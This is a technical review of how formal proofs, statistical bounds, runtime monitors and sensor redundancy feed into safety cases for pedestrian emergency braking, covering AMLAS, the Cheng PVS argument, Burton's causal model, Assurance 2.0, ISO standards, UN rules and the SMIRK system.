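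The calculation can also start from a required stopping probability and work back to the detection rate needed. In one example, the car must stop with a probability of at least 89% when the crossing is one unit away. According to the analysis, the detector must then recognize at least 96% of pedestrians at that distance. A supplier could design a detector to meet such a figure, but the figure depends on the same assumption about successive frames.

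### Following the image through to the steering

*Testing Between the Test Cases* does not use a separate model of the detector's errors. It starts from a set of images and calculates how far each could change a car's steering. The study is one of the few attempts to link a network verifier's result to what a vehicle does, although it does not involve pedestrians.

The researchers trained four small steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun. The smallest network has 5,152 ReLUs and the largest has 101,888. The car travels at a constant 20 mph.

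For points along the route, the simulator renders the same view twice, for example in clear weather and in fog. The input set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1.

The verifier has only one unknown number per view, s, so CROWN can bound the steering quickly. The analysis splits the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the change in steering for each, and averages the changes over the whole route.

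They compared this average with a tolerance based on the size of the lane. The simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At speed v, a steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by

y = v² T² Δδ / (2L).

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The researchers chose T by observing when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value for the arterial road.

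| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

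The calculation and the drives agree in ten of the twelve cases. They disagree in the other two because the calculation allows fog or darkness to vary in strength from one point to the next, while each drive used one strength throughout. Some patterns of varying strength exceeded the tolerance by about 20%, so the refusals were not due to loose bounds.

Two of the agreements are less convincing because the calculation probably gave the right result for the wrong reason. For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering change in full-strength fog was 0.69 of the tolerance, which should have been safe. It exceeded the tolerance, at 1.01, only for a blend with s = 0.41. The drives took place in full-strength fog, and the car left its lane on every one. The paper presents the result at s = 0.41 as a failure hidden between the test cases, but a problem at an intermediate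 strength can't explain failures at full strength. The low-sun result has the same problem, with 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60.

Averaging is a likely cause, because a network that steers too far left on the first half of a route and too far right on the second can have an average error of zero and still leave its lane twice. A certificate here is a proven bound on average error, and inferring from it that the car will stay in its lane is an engineering estimate. An average over the route would be useless for pedestrian detection, because one missed person would hardly change it.

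The paper acknowledges its narrower limits. All the evidence comes from a simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and steering as the only learned command. The simulator's rain varies randomly, so the researchers could not represent it as a blend of two images. They also say the suspected failures at intermediate strengths need separate driving tests.

### Checking the assumptions on the road

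Each of these approaches relies on assumptions that can become false during a journey. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for this while the car is driving. It cannot directly check whether the detector's error exceeds the limit in the contract, because the car doesn't know the true distance to the pedestrian.

One solution, used in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), is to invert the contract and calculate every true state that could have produced a given estimate. Under the 10% contract above, an estimate of 33 metres means that the person is at least 30 metres away, so the controller can act as if the distance were 30 metres. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a mapping from data and used it to land a small drone safely on a pad, which the drone failed to do without it. The set of states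 their mapping gives contains the true one only with high probability. Inverting the contract also helps little when the detector misses a pedestrian. If the contract allows misses, an image with no box is consistent with both an empty road and a person standing in the road.

Monitors can instead check for suspicious sequences of perception estimates. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for finding which sequences would keep the vehicle safe even under worst-case assumptions about perception. The resulting monitor uses only the estimates, so it can run in the vehicle. For a pedestrian, it might react when a box 25 metres ahead disappears for several frames. It would not react this way to a person the detector never found, because there would be no box to disappear. Other monitors, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, check for inputs unlike the training data.

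A separate, simpler perception channel could catch some of the remaining misses. *Safe Perception* (2022) argues for one after testing a lidar detector that missed a truck directly ahead when its confidence threshold changed by 0.1.

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond to it safely. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000 will raise 36 an hour at ten images a second, and a car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind. Waiting for several alarms in a row before braking reduces the number of false responses but leaves less distance to stop. At 50 km/h, a warning that arrives when the person is 15 metres away is too late. Monitors are therefore better suited to conditions that change slowly, such as thickening fog or a dirty lens, because the car can slow down before a pedestrian appears.

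### Radar, lidar and shared failures

A second sensor can detect people the camera misses, but the benefit depends on how the car combines the two. The following figures assume that the camera system misses 7% of pedestrians, the radar misses 2%, each has a false alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent.

| When the car brakes | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| If either sensor reports a person | 0.14% | 1.99% |
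| Only if both do | 8.86% | 0.01% |

SMIRK resembles the second row because its camera detector runs only after the radar has detected something. Its radar protects mainly against needless braking and cannot make up for a pedestrian the camera misses.

Redundancy is also attractive because it could reduce testing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that direct evidence of better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than €1 trillion to label. If two systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million. Engineers could support that figure by testing each system on about 3,700 cases without a failure, instead of testing the pair on three million.

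The saving disappears if the systems tend to fail on the same cases. For two systems with failure rate p and correlation ρ between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρ p (1 − p).

Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, and still found correlations close to 0.60. With p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.60 raises the joint failure rate from one in a million to about one in 1,670. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the one-in-a-million rate. To show that the correlation is smaller than that, testers would have to look for joint failures that occur about once in a million cases, which requires most of the testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

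The researchers also simulated different sensors by giving each network a different flat view of the same three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation between the networks' errors, but not enough to achieve the theoretical saving. Special training could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. A camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so their errors may well be less correlated, but that has to be measured on the road.

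Sensors that work on different principles can still share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. A pedestrian standing still in the road could be such an object. The paper recommends modelling these shared causes of failure explicitly, because using different sensors reduces their influence but doesn't remove it.

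Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify sensor faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination. This makes it easier to notice threats that several sensors share. For example, their review cites studies in which temperature changes upset the calibration of both lidar and radar. The researchers also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Engineers could use it to check whether a fault in one sensor coincides with a weakness in another. The researchers warn that combining sensors can hide a fault without identifying which sensor has it, so a car may lose its redundancy without anyone noticing.

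The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of safety. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers. At night, a radar may detect a person in dark clothes whom a camera misses. But adding a radar doesn't protect against an error in the software that processes data from both sensors, such as the one that discarded the object's history in the Tempe crash.

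### Proofs about the physical world

All these arguments depend on mathematical descriptions of things outside the computer, and researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee these can support. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety guarantees for AI systems from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to that model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) replies that proofs apply to symbols, and that models of the physical world cannot be made accurate enough for strong guarantees. Dickson accepts that proofs may cover rough approximations over short periods, but doubts that anyone can collect precise enough data about the starting conditions.

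Emergency braking is a favourable case for Dalrymple and colleagues because it lasts only about 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h and the physics is well understood. The model can also assume a range of tyre grip rather than an exact value, which could be wrong. If it assumes a braking rate of at least 3.5 m/s², half the usual value, a proof covers every road surface that provides at least that much, but the car must then allow almost 35 metres to stop instead of 21. Dickson's point about starting conditions still applies on ice, because a car cannot easily measure the grip ahead before it brakes.

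The pedestrian's behaviour is harder to enclose in a useful range. Let someone stand two metres from the car's path, free to run into it at 3 m/s at any moment. They can reach the path in 0.67 seconds. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² can guarantee not to run into them only if

0.5v + v²/14 ≤ 0.67v,

which limits it to about 8 km/h. No car could drive at a normal speed past a busy pavement under that rule. A model that assumes people usually stay on the pavement permits normal speeds, but then the guarantee excludes the person who steps out.

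Images are harder still, because nobody has a trustworthy range for everything a camera might record when a person is present. *Testing Between the Test Cases* first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well by an ordinary measure of image similarity. It abandoned the formula because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Both kinds of fog were artificial, and even between them, similar images did not have similar effects on the network.

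Later work has mostly tried to make the dependence on a model measurable. Mitra and colleagues, including Dalrymple's co-author Sanjit Seshia, accept in their survey that the link between a perception contract and the real network has to rest on data. Peper and colleagues similarly propose validating the perception model where the system will operate. For cameras, this concedes much of Dickson's objection, but the proofs still have value. In the braking example, the proof reduces an open-ended question about safety to two measurable ones: how often the estimated distance is more than 10% too long, and how often the detector misses a person four times in a row.

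## How verification results support a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a car is acceptably safe, set out so that a reviewer can check each step. The argument has to connect two separate results, a proof that the controller brakes in time and a measurement of how often the detector fails, with assumptions about brakes and roads.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links the parts of an argument. For a car that must stop for a person standing in the road, the main parts might be:

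- Claim: at 50 km/h, the car stops before it reaches the person.
- Strategy: argue separately about the controller and the detector.
- Claim about the controller: it stops the car in time if the estimated distance is at most 10% too long and the detector never misses more than three frames in a row. The evidence is a proof.
- Claim about the detector: its errors stay within these limits. The evidence is test data.
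- Assumptions: the brakes slow the car by 7 m/s², and the person is visible from far enough away.

Both lower claims can have good evidence and still fail to support the top claim. Suppose the testers measure distance to the middle of the person's body, while the proof relies on the distance to the part closest to the car. The detector could then pass every test, and the car could still hit an outstretched leg.

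A GSN diagram can also record the context of a claim, such as the ODD, and a justification for each strategy. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notation arranges an argument but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram only after they have made their decisions.

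### Verification in the six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers used, covers only the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Engineers follow it alongside development and return to earlier stages when later ones expose a problem. Most of the examples below come from Hawkins and colleagues.

| Stage | Task | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the vehicle needs from the component | From 50 metres away, identify people on or close to a crossing |
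| 2. Requirements | Turn this into something measurable | Locate each person to within 5 pixels, in any pose and in the expected range of light |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect suitable images | Include sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| 4. Learning | Choose, train and tune the network | Compare several designs on internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Check each requirement independently of the developers | Test on images the developers have not seen, prove properties, or do both |
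| 6. Deployment | Install the network and test it in the vehicle | Check that the car notices when the light is too poor |

Formal verification is used in the fifth stage of AMLAS, where every requirement needs at least one verification activity. A team that chooses proof, which Borg and colleagues did not, must also show that the formal property adequately represents the requirement and that the verifier's mathematical model adequately represents the trained network and its surroundings. AMLAS gives no pattern for arguing the second point, which would have to rule out harmful differences between the model and the network in rounding, weights and image preprocessing.

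Whether to use a test or a proof depends on the requirement. A proof about brightness can help support the lighting requirement, at least for images close to the photographs it covers. A proof over a pixel ball contributes almost nothing to the pose requirement, because no image in the ball shows the person in a noticeably different pose.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that knowing a network tolerates changes of less than 0.06 per pixel around one image is of little help in judging how it handles rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.06 is about 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly twice the largest change allowed in the competition benchmarks that use networks trained to be verifiable.

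AMLAS also takes the requirements from the first stage as given. If the car needs to detect people from 70 metres away but the requirement specifies 50, the error could go unnoticed even with a perfect AMLAS argument. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify the distance.

### An argument with two missing premises

Cheng and colleagues used formal logic to check whether the conclusion of a small safety argument followed from its premises. They started with containment, the requirement that the predicted box cover the whole labelled box. Real detectors often don't meet this requirement, so the team added a step after non-max suppression that enlarges every predicted box.

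The method derives the amount of enlargement from the training images. For each box that fails to cover its label, it calculates how much wider and taller the box must be to do so. Suppose a predicted box and its label are both 40 pixels wide, but the prediction lies 18 pixels too far to the right. Its centre is then 38 pixels from the label's left edge, so the box must be 76 pixels wide to cover the label, or 1.9 times its original width.

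The researchers' illustration has three boxes:

| Predicted box | Width must grow by | Height must grow by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 times | No change |
| Second | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Third | No change | No change |

The method takes the largest value in each column and applies both to every future box. This multiplies each box's area by 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28, even if the box was already perfect. A perfect 40 by 100 box becomes 76 by 120 and has an IoU of 4,000 / 9,120 = 0.44 with its label. It would pass a containment test but fail one that also required an IoU of 0.5.

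The safety goal, G1, is that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in every image from the ODD. The first version of the argument had two premises:

- E1: the training data faithfully represent the ODD.
- E2: on the training images, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

G1 does not follow, though a reviewer might well accept the argument, because G1 is about people and no premise connects the labels to people. Suppose the annotators drew every label down to the ankles, leaving out the feet, and the car only ever encounters its own training images. The data would then represent the ODD about as well as possible, and the enlarged boxes could cover every label, but they could still leave every foot uncovered.

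Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into PVS, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. To complete the proof, they had to add two more premises:

- E3: on the training images, every label covers the actual pedestrian.
- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

On any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the person (E3), so by E4 the enlarged box covers the person. E1 extends this result from the training images to the whole ODD, which gives G1.

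PVS needs E4 stated explicitly, obvious as it looks, because the researchers never defined "cover" geometrically, so the program treats it only as a relation between two objects called boxes. The premise is also not true of every measure of a good detection. For example, if three identical boxes are 40 pixels wide and each is 12 pixels to the right of the one before, neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.54, but the first and last have an IoU of only 0.25. The step from box to label to person would therefore have failed if the argument had used an IoU of at least 0.5 instead of containment.

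PVS checks that the goal follows from the premises, but engineers still have to establish that the premises are true. They can easily check E2 by running the detector on every training image. E2 fails if the detector returns no box for even one labelled person, because there is no box to enlarge. Cheng and colleagues designed the method for misplaced boxes, so missed pedestrians need a separate remedy. Engineers can check E3 by inspecting the labels, though this is slow.

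### Why the training data cannot carry the argument

E1 is far harder to establish. In words, it only asks for representative data. Its formal version is

for every Behavior, F₁ and F₂: if Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d)) holds for every training image d, it holds for every image d from the ODD.

Here DNN(d) is the detector's output for image d. F₁ can be any operation on that output, such as enlarging the boxes, and F₂ can be any function that assigns a box to an image, such as the person's true position. Behavior is any relation between the two results. The proof of G1 uses "covers" as the Behavior, but E1 has to hold for every other choice.

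As an artificial example, suppose F₂ returns one fixed box, A, for every training image and a different box for every other image. Let Behavior mean "F₂ returns A". Behavior then holds for all training images, so according to E1 it must also hold for every image from the ODD. But F₂ returns A only for training images, so E1 requires every image from the ODD to be in the training set already.

No dataset can meet that condition, because a single new photograph of a street violates it. The proof in PVS is correct, but one of its premises is false for any real car. Cheng and colleagues describe the condition as extremely strong and say they chose it to keep the example simple. As an alternative, they mention bounds on how much worse a network performs on new data, and they leave a measurable version of E1 to future work.

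E1 could be repaired by limiting it to the one behaviour that matters: if the enlarged boxes cover every person in the training images, they cover every person in the ODD. This version could be true. But the other premises already establish that the boxes cover every person in the training images, so accepting the revised E1 amounts to accepting G1. Writing out the logic has exposed the assumption about labels, but nearly all the empirical work remains to be done.

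A statistical guarantee is possible if it covers nearly every pedestrian rather than every pedestrian. Engineers could take 999 pedestrians who were not in the training data and enlarge the detector's boxes by the largest width and height ratios that any of them required. If the detector finds all 999, a new pedestrian from the same source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a larger width ratio, and the same is true for height. The enlarged box therefore covers the new pedestrian's label with a probability of at least 99.8%. Ratios taken from the training images, as in the original method, would probably be too small because detectors usually perform better on images they were trained on.

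Local robustness proofs would strengthen a different part of the argument. If a verifier proved containment for every slight variation of every training image, E2 would cover those variations too, but the gap between the training images and images captured on the road would barely narrow.

### Why confidence scores cannot repair a missing premise

Some safety engineers assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and use these to calculate confidence in the top claim. One formula for this is Dempster's rule, which combines degrees of belief from separate sources. Cheng and colleagues use their example to show that full confidence in E1 and E2 could produce full confidence in G1, although G1 does not follow from them. They conclude that the calculated confidence is at best an upper bound.

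The formula combines only the premises entered into it. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in each of E1 and E2. Treating these as independent gives 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. That figure omits the premise that the labels enclose the people. If the engineers are only 60% confident in that premise, the chance that all the premises hold is at most 60%, and more evidence for E1 or E2 cannot raise that limit. If the premise is false, the enlarged boxes might still cover everyone, but the argument would give no reason to expect it.

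Once the list of premises is complete, adding up the doubt in each one is often enough. With 99% confidence in each of E1, E2 and E3, the total doubt is at most 3%, so all three hold with at least 97% confidence. This is true even if the doubts are related, for example because the same team collected the images and drew the labels. E4 adds no doubt because it is a mathematical fact about rectangles.

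### From a proof to a lower failure rate

Even a valid argument needs some way to judge how much each piece of evidence reduces the risk. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes tracing each failure back to its origin. In the case of a missed pedestrian, the chain might look like this:

1. Cause: the training images include few people in dark coats at dusk.
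2. Insufficiency: the network has learned to rely on contrast between a person and the background.
3. Triggering condition: the car meets someone in a dark coat at dusk.
4. Error: the network returns no box.
5. Failure: no later step, such as a comparison with radar, makes up for the error, and the car does not brake.

Engineers can break the chain by collecting better images, testing how sensitive the network is to contrast, restricting the operational design domain to daylight, or adding a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light.

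Burton expresses the overall requirement as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A states the assumptions about the input, M(i) is the system's output and G is what the output must satisfy. This has the same form as a verifier's task. Burton considers it impossible in practice to prove the contract for every input, so he replaces it with a requirement on probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ the acceptance criterion.

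The probability that a detector misses a pedestrian depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test set appear at dusk, it misses 1.95% overall. In a winter month when 20% of encounters happen at dusk, the same detector misses 4.8%.

Burton therefore combines four categories of evidence: measured failure rates, studies of particular weaknesses in the network, measures that catch errors while the car is driving, and measures that improve the design. Formal verification belongs mainly to the study of weaknesses. His example analysis for pedestrian detection also lists robustness certificates and comparison with other sensors as measures during operation against missed pedestrians.

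Local proofs mainly address misses that come from oversensitivity to small changes in the image. If a detector misses a share mₖ of pedestrians because of weakness k, and other measures catch a share cₖ of those misses, the remaining miss rate is

Σ mₖ(1 − cₖ).

Suppose a detector misses 7% of pedestrians, 1 percentage point because of small image changes and 6 because the person looks unfamiliar. If a second sensor catches half of each group, the system misses 3.5%. Eliminating the detector's sensitivity to small changes would lower this to 3%. Proofs of robustness to small changes would be much more useful for a detector with the opposite split. Finding out which split a detector has requires analysing its misses.

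Burton calls the final inference, from all this evidence to the actual failure rate, a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. He expects safety cases for machine learning to need statistical arguments even when they include other kinds of evidence.

### Looking for reasons the claim could be false

People who build a safety case want it to succeed and may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose searching systematically for defeaters, which are reasons a claim, argument or piece of evidence might be wrong. "The labels leave out people's feet" is a defeater for the first version of the enlargement argument.

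Their framework also limits the kinds of steps an argument may take. In a case for pedestrian detection, the five permitted steps might appear as follows:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "detects people safely" with containment.
- Substitution replaces one thing with another, such as people with their labels.
- Decomposition splits a claim, perhaps into day and night.
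- Calculation derives a number, such as a stopping distance.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or a proof.

Some steps need a side claim that explains why they are valid. For example, replacing people with labels requires the side claim that the labels enclose the people (E3). An author who followed the framework would have had a good chance of finding this missing premise without a theorem prover.

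Developers can respond to a defeater in three ways. Suppose a detector's test images contain no snow. The team could collect snowy images and show that the detector still finds pedestrians in them, which defeats the objection. It could exclude snow from the ODD and make the car refuse to drive in it, which mitigates the problem. Otherwise, the team has to accept the gap as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case fails to support its top claim if a significant doubt remains that nobody can eliminate or mitigate. But under Assurance 2.0, practitioners decide how much doubt is significant.

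Counting defeaters does not settle that question. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that records the number of resolved defeaters against the total, so 19|20 means one is still open. The open defeater could be a spelling mistake in a test report or a finding that the detector never detects wheelchairs. The count also omits any defeater nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, list confidence measurement, residual doubts and confirmation bias among the framework's unsolved problems.

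The most useful defeaters for a formal proof usually concern how it connects to the rest of the safety case. A reviewer might object that the verifier has a bug, which proof certificates would address, or that the car runs a quantized version of the network, which would require verifying that version. But if the objection is that the property allows a box with an IoU of 0.5 to leave half the person uncovered, a different property is needed.

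### What current standards ask for

The main car safety standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448 covers the limitations of systems that work as designed.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 works. Engineers identify hazards, set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, look for conditions that could trigger a failure, and choose validation targets, such as a distance to drive without an incident. They must evaluate known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

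In the standard's example for emergency braking, the system should brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If all the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the reference distance is M / A. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, the reference distance is 6 million kilometres. If needless braking occurs at random at a constant average rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 18 million kilometres without braking needlessly to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this target.

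Formal proof suits the part of the safety case that covers known scenarios, where engineers can specify the relevant images or vehicle states. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

Whether a detector receives this scrutiny can depend on its classification. Under ISO 26262, some driver-assistance functions fall below the lowest safety level because a human driver remains in control. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that perception networks in this class can still cause hazards covered by ISO 21448. In their example, a network wrongly classifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver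 lets go of the wheel.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Its introduction explains that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on processes or products. The document therefore focuses on principles for a project-specific safety argument, and includes a causal model of the sort Burton proposed. Its table of contents lists component testing, virtual and physical testing, and safety validation, but has no heading for formal verification. ISO now lists the document as due for revision. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, write that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but leaves open how they can verify it.

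The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to choose and use formal methods to prove robustness. It is not specific to cars, and it treats formal methods as complementary to statistical analysis.

This standard states that local proofs do not extend to other samples in the dataset. Global properties would cover those samples, but they are harder to define for images because a single pixel value has no meaning of its own. Users must describe the network's domain with clearly defined attributes. One example for face recognition gives a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and notes that detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible. A similar description for pedestrians would be more precise than the "clear daylight" in SMIRK's ODD.

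UL 4600 is a safety-case standard for products that operate without human supervision, so it covers a driverless taxi but not an emergency brake that assists a driver. The third edition, of March 2023, added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable but, according to UL, prescribes no overall design process and leaves most methods open. A manufacturer can therefore include a proof but would have to explain its relevance. According to the scope given in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

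On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation.

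Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, and they have to monitor their vehicles after release. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of the Global Technical Regulation did not set one performance threshold for all vehicles. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests as the means of validation. It does not mention formal proof, though a manufacturer could presumably include one in the safety case. Like UL 4600, these rules cover systems that do all the driving, so they do not apply to a detector used only for driver assistance.

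### Matching results to claims

One counterexample refutes a claim about an input set, so a refutation needs less supporting argument than a proof. In AMLAS, a counterexample is a reason to revisit the requirements, the data or the training. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, add that developers can retrain a network on counterexamples.

Refuting a claim about the road takes one more step, because a pattern of tiny pixel changes that no camera would record does not show that the detector fails in traffic. Proofs and statistical results also need further premises before they can support a claim about the car:

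| Result | What it can support | Further premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local proof | The detector returns an acceptable box for every permitted change to one photograph | The label encloses the person, the property matches the safety requirement, and the program in the car behaves like the verified network. A claim about the road also needs evidence that the proved sets contain the images the car will meet |
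| Counterexample | The detector violates the property on a particular image | The failure also occurs in the installed program. A claim about the road also needs evidence that a camera in the ODD could record such an image |
| Statistical bound | With stated confidence, the detector misses at most a given share of pedestrians | The test pedestrians represent those the car will meet, the calculation allows for related errors, the labels are correct, and nobody has changed the detector since the test |
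| Closed-loop proof | The car avoids a collision as long as perception errors stay within stated limits | The detector stays within those limits, including the limit on consecutive misses, and the brakes, the road and the pedestrian behave as the model assumes |

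## A complete safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK because researchers had no open driver-assistance system with a machine-learned component and a complete safety case to study. In 2022 they published the code, the images and the full safety case. SMIRK is old and runs only in a simulator, but the published counts are detailed enough to recalculate its results, and some of the recalculated results are less favourable than the published conclusions.

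### From radar signal to braking

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software estimates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes its motion. If the time is under four seconds, the next step begins.
2. A YOLOv5 detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the detected box resemble the training images.
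4. A set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If no step has ruled out a pedestrian, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The anomaly detector is meant to prevent needless braking. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the contents of the box to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original amount. Because it was trained almost entirely on images of people, it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. The software rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

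The autoencoder could not reliably tell people from cylinders closer than 10 metres, so SMIRK doesn't use it at that range. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. Later images therefore can't correct a wrong rejection, though they may let YOLOv5 detect a person it missed earlier.

The team chose the threshold of 0.004 so that the autoencoder would reject about as many objects as there were non-pedestrians in the validation images. This ignores how much worse it is to miss a person than to brake for a cone. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) instead designs the anomaly detector for a similar YOLO-based braking system to minimise risk, and tests it on simulated heavy rain.

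All of SMIRK's images come from the simulator. Eight human figures each go through the same 616 scenarios, crossing a straight road or moving along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Five grey shapes represent everything that isn't a person. The team divided them as follows:

| Use | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
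| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Little varies besides the figures, the shapes and the clouds. The tests therefore mainly measure whether SMIRK recognizes new people in a familiar place.

### Where the requirements came from

SMIRK adapts many of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Britain in daylight. The paper starts with the requirement that the car must stop if someone is crossing, and derives the detector's requirements from it.

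Their detector must identify pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. They chose this distance because they say a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h every second needs around 50 metres to stop. Such a car would actually stop within 25 metres, because it brakes for three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it did not slow down. The apparent mistake makes the requirement safer, because it gives the car 1.5 seconds to confirm a detection before it has to brake.

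Gauerhof and colleagues also require the detector to miss a person in no more than one of five images, because the software that receives its output ignores changes lasting a single image. SMIRK uses a looser version of this rule, which differs in three ways. First, SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second instead of the original study's 30, so five images span half a second instead of a sixth of a second. Second, SMIRK's written requirement allows 1% of five-image sequences to have two or more misses. Third, the tests raised that limit to 3%.

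The requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy has a weaker basis. The figure comes from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use 0.93 in an example of a performance requirement. They also stress that system safety requirements should state how much risk is acceptable, based for instance on an existing system or a standard. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, but it sets no acceptable failure rate. Borg and colleagues checked the 93% in a feasibility study and in system tests. These checks can show that SMIRK works with such a detector in the tested scenarios, but not that 93% is safe enough.

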